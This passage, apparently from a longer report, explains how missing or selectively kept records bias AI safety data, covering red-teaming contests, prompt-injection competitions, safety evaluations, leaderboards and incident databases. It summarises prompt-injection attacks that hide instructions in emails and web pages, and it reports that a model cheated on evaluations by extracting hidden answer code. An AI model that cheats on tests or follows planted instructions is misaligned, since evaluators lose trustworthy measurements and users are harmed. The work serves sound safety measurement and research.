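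This fits OpenAI's account, but Sharma and colleagues also had no ratings from users who stayed silent. A grateful user in distress may be more likely to press thumbs-up than a programmer whose code works, so some of the difference in approval could come from who chooses to rate.

They also found that potentially harmful conversations became more common in the rated data, especially after May 2025. One explanation they consider is that people changed what they rate. Suppose 200 rated conversations include 10 potentially harmful ones, or 5%. If better models then eliminate 100 complaints about simple mistakes, the same 10 make up 10% of the ratings, even though potentially harmful conversations are no more frequent than before.

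Researchers could check for the same trend among unrated conversations, but Anthropic keeps those for a shorter time than rated ones, which is why the study used the rated data. Deleting old conversations protects users' privacy, but it also means that whether a conversation is available for later study can depend on whether the user rated it. A developer could retain some of the information that would otherwise be lost by classifying a random sample of all conversations each month and keeping only the totals.

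## Which red-team attempts and findings are recorded and released

An unreported failure in red-teaming can be either an unsuccessful attack that the tester leaves out of the log or a real fault in the model that a tester finds but the developer never discloses.

The table shows how each affects the attack success rate when testers make 1,000 attempts and 100 succeed, a true rate of 10%.

| What happens to the record | Successes on record | Attempts on record | Attack success rate |
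|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is missing | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Testers submit every success but only 100 of the 900 failures | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| The developer withholds 60 successes | 40 | 940 | 4% |
| Testers submit 200 attempts and the developer withholds 60 successes | 40 | 140 | 29% |
| Testers submit 200 attempts and the developer withholds 89 successes | 11 | 111 | 10% |

In the three middle rows, the data are missing not at random (MNAR) because an attempt's chance of being in the record depends on whether it succeeded. The last rate is correct only because the record happens to lack the same share of successes and failures, 89%. The 11 published successes would probably be the mildest, so the record would still understate how badly the model can misbehave.

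Two extra numbers would repair the rate in every row: how many attempts the testers made, and how many successes the developer withheld.

### Anthropic's 2022 dataset

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) documents almost every step of a red-teaming project at Anthropic. The models are long obsolete, but the paper is still a useful guide to how a red-teaming record is made.

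Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks on 12 models, without knowing which model they were attacking. An attack was a conversation, usually of one to four turns. At each turn the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, and at the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Workers reported success about 35% of the time, so the dataset includes many failed attacks. Three reviewers then rated the success of each of 1,000 attacks and tagged its topic.

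| Gap in the record | Mechanism | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only 1,000 attacks have topic tags | MCAR within each of two models | Reviewers received a random 500 attacks on each model |
| One model received 46% of the attacks | MAR given the model | Anthropic chose to collect more for it, and the file identifies the model |
| About 50 workers made about 80% of the attacks | MAR at best, given the worker | The file has worker IDs, but not the reasons why others stopped |
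| Workers chose topics within their own risk tolerance | MNAR | The content of a missing attack is the reason it is missing |
| 209 workers have no demographic survey reply | Undecidable | Nothing links the survey to the attacks |
| Reviewers could skip an attack after a preview | Probably MNAR | Harmful text is what they were rating and also what they might avoid |
| A filter deleted conversations with personal data | MNAR for outsiders | The deleted text triggered the deletion |
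| The file lacks some attack types that staff found internally | Undecidable | There is no public log of the internal attempts |

To check whether the most prolific workers had distorted Anthropic's results, Ganguli and colleagues refitted their comparisons between models with a separate term for each worker, and the main findings held. That supports the comparisons, but it can't show what the other 270 or so workers would have tried if they had continued. The payment scheme also encouraged repetition, because most workers earned a fixed amount for each set of five conversations. Some produced attacks in bulk by changing a word or two in a template.

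Of the 115 red-team workers who answered the demographic survey, 74 (64%) had a college degree. Ganguli and colleagues compare this with 33% of the US population and conclude that the red team was better educated. In the worst case, the share of all 324 workers with a degree could be as low as 23%, if no nonrespondent had one, or as high as 87%, if they all did. The conclusion is still probably right, because the red team would match the population only if about 16% of the nonrespondents had a degree, a quarter of the rate among those who replied.

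The privacy filter may have changed the recorded success rate of the 916 attacks in which workers tried to make a model reveal personal information. It removed conversations with text that looked like a US address, phone number or identity number, and such text is more likely to appear when the attack works. If 400 of the 916 attacks had succeeded, and the filter had removed 300 of those along with 50 failures, the recorded success rate would be 18% instead of 44%. Anthropic kept the unfiltered data and could check this. The paper doesn't give the number of deletions, and outsiders can't calculate it because the paper gives 38,961 as both the number of attacks collected and the number released. Worker IDs run from 0 to 318, which leaves at least five of the 324 workers unaccounted for.

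In the dataset's documentation, Ganguli and colleagues answer "No" to a standard question about whether information is missing from individual records. The question excludes deliberate removals, so the answer isn't false, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the dataset is complete. Elsewhere they state that the dataset is incomplete. The workers didn't attack the models' ability to write code, and the release omits successful attacks that Anthropic's staff had found informally, such as asking a model to play a malicious character.

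Several of these gaps are justified. Nobody should have to write or read about child abuse to complete a dataset, and the filter protected people whose personal details might have been real. But Anthropic could have published the number of skips and deletions without weakening either protection.

### Conversations held, submitted and accepted

At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, 2,244 people attempted set challenges against eight chatbots, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a hidden credit card number or make a mistake in a sum. The organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, define a submission as a conversation a participant sends for grading because they believe it succeeded. Two prize contests run by the security company Gray Swan tested AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks.

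| Contest | Attempts | Submitted | Successes | Successes per attempt | Successes per submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 17,469 conversations | 6,384 | 2,702 | 15.5% | 42.3% |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | About 1.8 million | Not established | About 62,000 | 3.4% | Not established |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | 271,588 chats | 67,634 | 8,648 | 3.2% | 12.8% |

The DEF CON slides give the acceptance rate as 45.39% instead of 42.3%. The higher rate would fit if graders had finished only about 5,950 of the submissions. The ITPro Today article *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* mistakenly gives the number of accepted submissions, 2,702, as the total number submitted.

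The 17,469 figure counts conversations, each of which could include several attempts. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, written by one of the organizers, says that conversations averaged about ten turns and that a participant could try something new at each turn. Someone who succeeded on the twelfth message therefore had a success rate of one in one if conversations are counted, or one in twelve if messages are counted. The recap also reports that the conference network failed for about 30 minutes at noon on Friday. The resulting loss was close to MCAR because the outage didn't depend on what people were typing.

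The released DEF CON conversations don't identify the vendor of each model. According to the organizers' report, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some vendors supplied research models with little safety training and others systems with extra safety layers. If participants submitted attempts more selectively on some models than on others, an analyst with the model names could adjust for it. Without the names, the data would be MNAR, as in the earlier example where a developer discarded prompt lengths.

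*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the spring contest, in which almost 2,000 people tried to make agents break their operators' rules. The paper reports an average success rate of 12.7%, nearly four times the 3.4% in the table, because it divides successes by user sessions instead of attempts. Both figures are valid, but comparing 12.7% with another contest's rate per attempt would be misleading.

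*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the later contest. In it, 464 participants hid instructions in material such as emails and web pages, and tried to make an agent do something harmful without telling its user. They saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the chat for judging, and they left 203,954 chats unjudged. Dziemian and colleagues count all of these as failures, which gives a success rate of 3.2%. If all of them were successes, the rate would be 78%. The true rate is surely near the bottom of this range, since people competing for $40,000 in prizes had a strong incentive to submit anything that looked successful.

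Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the rates themselves. By the odds rule, selective submission doesn't distort a comparison if it is equally selective for each model. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and varied their order between participants, so people couldn't submit more readily against a model with a bad reputation. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a difference too large for selective submission alone to explain easily. But skill and effort were uneven, and Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the rates as measures of security in real use. These definitions will matter for comparing later rounds, which *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists through August 2026.

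Contest rules can also discourage people from submitting failures. The mobile industry association GSMA breaks ties in its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* by the share of each participant's submissions that succeeded. If two participants tied with ten successes each, one who submitted 12 attempts would rank above one who submitted 40.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a second DEF CON event, held in 2024, where a system logged every prompt and output so that the 495 participants couldn't support a claim about the model by choosing only the cases where it failed. Spot checks found that the logged data contradicted the arguments in several reports. The organizers wanted evidence of systematic faults, and they returned most of the 200 reports at the first stage of review because the flaw seemed insignificant. They then began paying $50 for interesting single examples,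 but so many arrived that at the end of the first day they stopped paying $50 for attacks that disguised the user's intent. An analyst who saw only the submissions might have mistaken a resulting drop in these attacks for a sign that the model had become harder to trick.

### Keeping only the attacks that worked

Some people who build red-team datasets choose which attacks to keep after seeing the results. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who create or reuse such datasets. One kept only prompts that had elicited harmful responses, and another filtered topics by what looked reasonable. Interviews with 22 people can't establish how common these practices are. Keeping only the successful prompts leaves out failed attacks, so the resulting dataset can't be used to estimate how often attacks succeed.

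Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has a 10% chance of working whenever someone sends it. A practitioner sends each prompt once and keeps the roughly 100 that work. If the developer reruns those prompts on the unchanged model, only about 10 will work, and the model will seem to have become far safer. Running the saved prompts afresh on both the old model and the new one avoids this error.

Real attacks also do not work every time. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their contest, and many failed even against the model they had originally beaten. In the Claude and GPT families, at least half worked again. A developer who expected all of them to work again could therefore mistake chance failures, up to 50% of the attacks, for an improvement in the model.

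The attacks in a red-teaming dataset depend on what testers were told to try. *STAR* (2024) compares its red-team conversations, for which the instructions emphasized race and gender, with those from Anthropic and DEF CON. One group of similar conversations, about gender and racial bias, included 1,013 from STAR and 45 from DEF CON. Another, about personal and financial data, included 7 from STAR and 494 from DEF CON, where the most popular challenge involved credit cards. These counts don't show that either project's models were better at protecting data or avoiding bias.

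Instructions also change how often attacks work. For *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 22,500 attacks on five other models, varying only the instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they defined the harm. The team also reviewed 228 earlier works. Some published their full instructions, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and some didn't describe them at all. When a harm is missing from the findings, readers who can't see the instructions can't tell whether anyone looked for it.

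### When a search finds nothing

Statisticians have a quick way to interpret a test with no failures. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in n random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

highest plausible failure rate = 3 / n

The rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at 0.3% when 1,000 tests produce no failures. A model that handled a million such inputs a day could still fail 3,000 times a day.

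The rule assumes that the investigator draws the tests independently and at random from the inputs of interest, and that the judge recognizes every failure. The organizers of the late 2025 contest could apply it by drawing 1,000 of the 203,954 unjudged chats at random and judging them. If none succeeded, the rule would give an upper bound of about 610 successes among all the unjudged chats, and the overall rate would be at most 3.4% instead of 3.2%. This would be a follow-up sample of the kind described earlier, and it would take little effort if the contest's automated judges could do the judging.

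The rule doesn't apply to the attacks themselves, because the attempts are not a random sample of any defined set of attacks. Participants chose what to try, adapted to each response and could abandon a hard scenario for an easier one. They found successful attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. If they had divided their 12,000 or so attempts evenly, each of the other 24 scenarios would have had about 320 attempts, and the rule would put the success rate there below 0.9%, but the next attacker could succeed more often than that.

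A single participant can greatly affect what a red-teaming contest finds. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks, all written by one participant, that worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Without that participant, the contest might have produced no evidence of this general weakness.

Attackers can also repeat a failed attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that an attack with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. They sent 160 requests from an earlier study to Llama 2, an old open model, 50 times each with no special technique. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The earlier study had sent each request once and reported 31%, though it used a different judge. By the same arithmetic, a model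 that passes 1,000 tests without a failure can still fail in the next 1,000. If its true failure rate is 0.3%, the highest rate that the clean result allows, another 1,000 random tries have a 95% chance of producing a failure.

A search with no findings shows that particular people, with a certain amount of time, access and instruction, found no fault that their judge could recognize. That result is worth reporting if the report also describes the effort. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) describes a 2026 exercise run by Singapore's government in which participants needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to extract a secret from a chatbot in English, but a simple question in Khmer worked at once. A team that stopped after an hour of testing in English would have found nothing.

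### Finding faults and estimating rates

Many red-teamers would reply that they aim to find faults, not to estimate a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and describe much red-teaming as a kind of "existence proof" that produces valuable examples without measuring anything. They criticize comparisons of success rates.

The reply holds when the conclusion is that a fault exists. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports at least one successful attack against every model in the late 2025 contest. Unlogged failures could not weaken that finding, however many there were. A developer who receives a working attack can investigate it without knowing how many others failed.

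Unlogged failed attempts matter when someone uses the records to compare two models, to claim that an update has halved the success rate, or to argue that a model is safe because testers found little. The people who use the records this way often didn't collect them, so logging failed attempts helps even when the original testers have no interest in them. It takes little extra work in a contest whose software already handles every message.

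Leaving faults undisclosed especially undermines red-teaming, because its purpose is to find them. The developer may still benefit from a private finding, but other developers whose models have the same weakness can't, and neither can customers deciding whether to trust the model.

### Findings that stay private

In October 2024, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and a US government partner held a red-teaming exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), who include the exercise's organizers, explain in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that they chose the testers from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier online contest with 457 participants. The testers attacked systems from four companies and assessed whether a government list of AI risks was useful for red-teaming.

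The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that about 40 testers found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards. As of 2025, the full report had not appeared, reportedly for political reasons. In a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), one participant confirmed that the report they had helped write was never published, and noted that it was due in January 2025, the month the US administration changed. Kennedy and colleagues describe the exercise's design but don't say how many faults the testers found.

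The figure of 139 has no denominator, and outsiders cannot tell how serious the faults were or which systems had them. They also cannot determine the missingness mechanism, because it depends on why officials shelved the report. If they shelved it because a new administration disliked the whole program, its absence has little to do with what the testers found. If they shelved it because the findings were embarrassing, the report is missing not at random (MNAR), and published exercises would on average make AI systems look safer than they are. Public accounts favor a political explanation, but a political reason could be either dislike of the program or embarrassment about the findings.

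Other findings from government testing have become public. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI has described two new vulnerabilities it learned of through its work with NIST, the US standards agency. The vulnerabilities could have let an attacker remotely control computers that OpenAI's agent was using. Companies are presumably more willing to describe faults they have already fixed, so published cases may overrepresent faults that were easy to fix.

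There are strong reasons to keep some findings private, at least for a while. A working attack shows anyone how to misuse the system, and it may also work on other models. Before releasing their data, Ganguli and colleagues considered that it could expose unknown weaknesses in deployed systems or help someone train a harmful model. They also listed bad publicity for Anthropic, which is a concern about reputation rather than safety, but they released the data anyway. The DEF CON organizers agreed to wait six months before disclosure, following the computer security practice of giving companies time to fix flaws. The organizers of the spring 2025 contest planned to keep their collection of attacks private, partly to prevent misuse and partly because developers could otherwise train their models to resist only those attacks.

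Organizers can also release different parts of the data to different groups. Dziemian and colleagues gave each company the attacks on its own models and gave the full data to the British and American government institutes. They publicly released the testing software and 95 attacks that had worked against Qwen, an open model, but not against any closed model. This is a careful compromise, but it makes the public sample MNAR by design. A researcher who tried the 95 attacks on the same closed models would find that almost none worked, because the organizers chose only attacks that had failed against those models.

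Publishing counts would remove much of the bias while giving attackers almost nothing they could use. For each broad category of harm, a developer could give the number of attempts, the number judged, the number of successes and the number withheld, with the reason for withholding them and a date for reconsidering that decision.

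## Lost trials and unpublished results in safety evaluations

Unlike red-teaming, which is improvised, a safety evaluation usually consists of a fixed list of tests, each run a planned number of times, so the developer knows how many results to expect. Results still go missing when individual trials are lost or when the developer never publishes the evaluation.

### Trials that drop out

Suppose a developer puts an AI agent through 1,000 trials, excludes 60 that produced no usable result, finds harmful behavior in 5 of the remaining 940, and reports a rate of 0.5%. Under the worst-case bounds described earlier, the rate across all 1,000 trials ranges from 0.5%, if none of the 60 would have been harmful, to 6.5% (65 of 1,000), if all of them would have been. Sampling error alone gives a much narrower range of about 0.2% to 1.2%.

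The upper bound is unlikely, but there is good reason to doubt that the 60 lost trials resemble the 940 completed ones. Long agent runs are more likely to hit a time limit, and they also give the agent more chances to do something wrong. Suppose 100 of the trials were long, 60 of those timed out, and 2 of the other 40 ended in harm. If the 60 had the same 5% rate of harm, they would add 3 harmful trials, bringing the overall rate to 0.8%. This adjustment assumes the data are missing at random (MAR) given length. That assumption fails if, for example, agents run out of time because they keep looking for a way around a blocked permission. If a quarter of the 60 would have ended in harm, the overall rate would be 2%.

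Harder tasks seem to lose more trials. In *AOS-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents manage changing workloads, 36 of 1,345 trials had no score. The hardest tier lost 4.4% of its trials and the medium tier 0.8%. Faults in the test software stopped nearly all of the unscored trials, but two stopped because the model refused to continue. In a safety test, refusing may be the right behavior, and dropping such trials would then make a model look worse than it is.

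Other evaluations lose far more. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench, a test of coding agents. Before analyzing failures, they removed the roughly 27% of trials that infrastructure faults had ended. They kept the timeouts, which accounted for more than half of the failed trials, and graded whatever the agent had left behind. Of the graded timeouts, 11.8% passed. An agent that can finish a task before timing out can also do harm in that time.

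Many developers rerun lost trials instead of dropping them. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up software, documents this practice in unusual detail. It lists 768 scored runs, 215 API failures, 108 cancellations and 65 valid runs that were replaced by newer ones. Scores never affected which runs counted, which rules out cherry-picking. But rerunning trials until they finish still overrepresents the kinds of runs that are less likely to crash. Suppose half the runs on a task are short, with a 1% chance of harm, and half are long, with a 10% chance. The true rate of harm is 5.5%. If half the long runs crash, two-thirds of completed runs are short, so the recorded rate is 4%, however often the developer reruns the crashes.

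An agent can also finish a trial without encountering the hazard. In some tasks in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), the hazard appears only after the agent writes to someone. If it never writes, the evaluators treat its trustworthiness as unmeasured. Suppose a capable agent encounters the hazard in 400 of 500 runs and does harm in 40, while a clumsy one encounters it in 100 of 500 and does harm in 20. The clumsy agent does harm in 4% of all runs and the capable one in 8%, but when only the runs with the hazard are counted, the rates are 20% for the clumsy agent and 10% for the capable one.

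### How to count and report them

Capability benchmarks often count a lost trial as a failure. *SkillsBench* (2026) gives a zero to the 78 of its 9,396 trials that had no scored result, mostly because a command timed out. *SpatialBench* (2025) does the same with crashes and calls the rule conservative because it penalizes models that crash. The same rule is lenient in a safety evaluation, because a crashed trial counted as "did not complete the harmful task" adds to the safe total. The developer then reports a lower bound on the rate of harmful completions as if it were the estimate.

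Software can also make the opposite mistake. In the simulated supply chain of *MANGO Arena* (2026), 22 of 288 calls to a DeepSeek model failed in the first round, and the software logged each failure as a rule violation by the agent. The paper recommends separately reporting how often an agent "never decided". *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports evaluation coverage, the number of scored runs divided by the number planned. In one set of experiments, coverage was 2,062 of 2,073, or 99.5%, and the researchers did not count the other 11 runs as refusals.

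An evaluation's result can depend heavily on how it counts attempts in which the model cheated. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR considered none of the figures robust, according to R&D World. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the discarded attempts included data from some of the most informative tasks.

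A developer can usually learn more about excluded trials by reading what is left of them. For the 60 in the example, a published breakdown might look like this:

| Reason for exclusion | Trials | What a reviewer can read | Harmful on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 35 | Everything up to the limit | 3 |
| Server crash | 12 | Nothing | Unknown |
| Software couldn't parse the answer | 5 | The full answer | 1 |
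| Grading model gave no verdict | 8 | The full answer | 3 |

The reviewers have found 7 more harmful trials, which raises the lower bound to 1.2%. The 8 ungraded answers are worth checking first, because a grading model may refuse to judge the most alarming text. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a test of safety graders in Chinese, excludes outputs that it can't convert into a verdict and says to treat them as a separate gap in coverage.

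The upper bound depends on whether the developer wants to know how often the agent does harm within the time limit or without one. If the limit applies, the 32 timed-out trials with no harm are complete observations, only the 12 crashes are missing, and the range is 1.2% to 2.4%. If customers will run the agent without that limit, the 32 are missing too, and the range is 1.2% to 5.6%. Time limits can change results a great deal, as Buchanan and colleagues found when a longer limit closed a 20-point gap between two software setups running the same model, GPT 5.4.

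### What developers publish

Outsiders seldom know that an unpublished evaluation took place, so auditors can only check what developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Twelve published evaluations of what their models could do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results at release, and only IBM published a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce.

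Wan, Klyman and colleagues suggest that capability results help sell a model, while risk results may invite lawsuits. If companies withhold their worst results for that reason, the unpublished results are missing not at random (MNAR). Counts of published results can't confirm this, because a company that published no risk results may have hidden them or never run the tests. The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025, but companies may not have become that much more secretive, because the researchers had changed the indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek.

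Even detailed reports leave a lot out. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reporting checklist for chemical and biological tests. Seven of the 23 criteria were not met by any of the reports, and no report stated concretely what results would have disproved its conclusions.

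In one of their examples, OpenAI used a multiple-choice version of a virology test, on which o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. On a harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The test's makers recommended the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out, so the choice isn't evidence of concealment, but someone who read only the report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

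The largest audit, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), covers 101,955 results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting that another team would need to rerun the test. None of the combinations for agent benchmarks recorded the evaluation's limits, which would help a reader judge how many runs might have timed out. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results, and no entry linked to a preregistration. The audit draws on public repositories, so it may miss details that developers published elsewhere.

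### Publishing the best of many runs

Selective publication can bias results even when every published number is accurate. Suppose a model does harm in 1% of trials, and its developer runs the same 1,000-trial evaluation ten times. A typical run has 10 harmful trials, but the lowest of the ten has about 5.5 on average. If the developer publishes only that run, the model looks almost twice as safe as it is. The same happens if the developer tests ten equally safe variants once each and publishes only the lowest result.

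The best-documented case comes from Arena, a leaderboard of chatbot quality. Providers could test many variants privately and make only the best one public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. The researchers also collected live comparisons from January to March 2025 and found 27 private variants from Meta, tested before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

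The researchers then tried it themselves. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, correctly points out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores of the identical copies have overlapping margins of error, each about 20 points. But a provider exploits this same random error when it keeps the higher score. A margin of 20 points implies a standard error of about 10, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. More votes reduce the error. In LMArena's own simulation, with 3,000 votes, the gain from 50 tests was about 11 points.

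Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from their simulations, but their figures are inconsistent. They give about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. The operator objects in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants. The objection is fair, because a variant that people really prefer deserves its higher score.

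LMArena also argues that the bias fades as new users vote. It promised that if more than 10 models were tested in parallel before a release, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 votes cast after its release. If the original 3,000 votes produced an 11-point bias, 2,000 new votes would reduce it to about 7 points. Calculating the public score from the new votes alone would remove the bias immediately.

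None of this would show the public how the other variants scored. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, complained that LMArena's first response did not address this point. He said the hidden scores would help people judge how well each company builds models. LMArena says that its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any provider can use it. That answers the charge of favoritism, but the other variants' scores are still unpublished.

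### When graders disagree

A complete set of trials can still give the wrong rate if the grader mislabels responses. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated evaluators the same 1,040 responses, which two older Llama models had written under an automated attack. The evaluators were a search for refusal phrases, three classifiers, and GPT-4o with four different sets of instructions. On the 520 responses from Llama 3, one classifier put the attack success rate at 1.9% and another at 7.7%, while the human annotator's labels gave 5.0%.

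All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 that the annotator had counted as successes, so the evaluators disagreed about most of the cases that matter. Some evaluators differed on what counts as harm, such as whether an obviously absurd fake news story is harmful. Others made errors, like the classifier that flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Only one annotator labeled the responses, so the human labels are a reference point and may be wrong.

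This is mismeasurement rather than missing data, because every response had a verdict (R = 1), but it can be just as large. The evaluators differed by 5.8 percentage points, while the 60 excluded trials left a gap of 6 points between the worst-case bounds. The full 6 points is an unlikely extreme, whereas the 5.8-point difference is between evaluators that researchers use.

The two problems can compound. One of the eight evaluators missed 21 of the 48 successes. If a grader with that miss rate found 5 harmful trials among 940, the true number might be closer to 9, not counting any harm in the 60 excluded trials. Publishing only the lowest of ten runs would make the undercount worse, since it favors runs in which the grader missed more by chance.

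Selection can exaggerate harm too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that when an attack tries many responses, a single response judged harmful gives low confidence that the attack worked. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, someone who makes 100 attempts against a model that never responds harmfully has a 63% chance of recording at least one false success.

### What developers could disclose

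A developer who preregisters an evaluation publishes the number of trials, the time limit, the rules for excluding trials and the denominator before seeing any results. *ETA* (2026), on AI systems that control robots, requires researchers to fix the exclusion rules and the denominator in advance, and counts a timeout as a failure rather than a reason to exclude the trial. A public plan also shows that an evaluation was due, so readers can ask about results that never appear. But it can't show what happened in a trial that crashed, and a developer can still run an unregistered pilot and register only the tests that went well.

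Complete logs fill some of that gap by letting a reviewer read the unfinished trials, apply a second grader and count the reruns. Few developers would publish all their logs, so an independent reviewer has to check them in private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for this kind of third-party verification, with deep but secure access to nonpublic information.

Outside access helps readers less if the developer controls what the evaluator can publish. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. There is no sign that they blocked a finding, but a veto means publication can depend on the result. For METR's later *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR nonpublic information and let it publish without their approval, according to *Embedded Assessments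 for Frontier AI* (2026).

Some details should stay private. Test questions about making biological weapons could help someone make them, and publishing a benchmark's questions lets developers train on them. Companies also have to protect their security measures, and they may refuse to take part in voluntary assessments if they can't redact anything. In their audit, Reed and colleagues sensibly accepted a third party's confirmation where a developer had left out a detail for security reasons. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that evaluators could state whether any redactions affect their conclusions. As with counts of red-team attempts, none of these reasons applies to the number of trials that a developer planned, ran, excluded and graded.

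## What incident databases miss

A safety evaluation has a planned number of trials, but nobody knows how many harms AI systems cause once people are using them.

### What the databases hold

Three public databases supply most of the evidence. The AI Incident Database relies on submissions that human editors review, while the OECD's monitor uses language models to sort news articles. The third, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository, accepts cases from anyone, and reviewers check them before publication. Its scope is wider and includes job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports that it held 1,009 incidents and 411 "issues" in September 2024.

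*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pooled all three databases as of early September 2026, merging duplicates and removing OECD reports in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part. That left 9,001 incidents since 2016: 2,872 from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC combined, and 6,129 from the OECD monitor alone. The two databases that depend on submissions therefore lack about two-thirds of the pooled incidents.

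These totals also depend on what counts as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. The authorities took many of the families' children into foster care. An editor could enter the scandal once or create an entry for every family, and it's unclear when the harm began or ended.

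### Six filters between a harm and the record

Mengesha and colleagues describe an incident's path into a public database as a funnel with six filters. They illustrate it with a chatbot that gives a user in the United States a shocking answer, and a credit-scoring model that gives lower scores to people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language.

1. **Detection.** Someone has to be able to notice the harm. The chatbot user sees the message at once, but a rejected borrower sees only the rejection.
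2. **Attribution.** Someone has to recognize that AI was responsible. The borrower may assume that a bank employee made the decision.
3. **Recording.** A record has to exist and survive. A screenshot is enough for the chatbot, while the bank may delete its old scores when it replaces the model.
4. **Disclosure.** The record has to reach a person who will report it. Journalists like stories about threatening chatbots, but a borrower may not be able to afford a lawyer, and the bank has good reason to stay quiet.
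5. **Capture.** The database has to pick up the report, which is less likely if it appeared only in a local newspaper.
6. **Scope.** The report has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

Mengesha and colleagues rank kinds of harm by how likely they are to get through the filters, but don't estimate the probabilities. The table uses invented probabilities, with 1,000 cases of each kind of harm. Each percentage is the share of the remaining cases that pass the filter.

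| Filter | Chatbot: share passing | Chatbot: cases left | Credit model: share passing | Credit model: cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 90% | 900 | 60% | 600 |
| Attribution | 90% | 810 | 60% | 360 |
| Recording | 80% | 648 | 60% | 216 |
| Disclosure | 50% | 324 | 30% | 65 |
| Capture | 50% | 162 | 25% | 16 |
| Scope | 90% | 146 | 90% | 15 |

The two harms are equally common, but the chatbot cases appear in the database ten times as often, even though no single filter favors them by more than two to one. The data are missing not at random (MNAR) because the kind of harm affects whether a case enters the record.

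### Who supplies the reports

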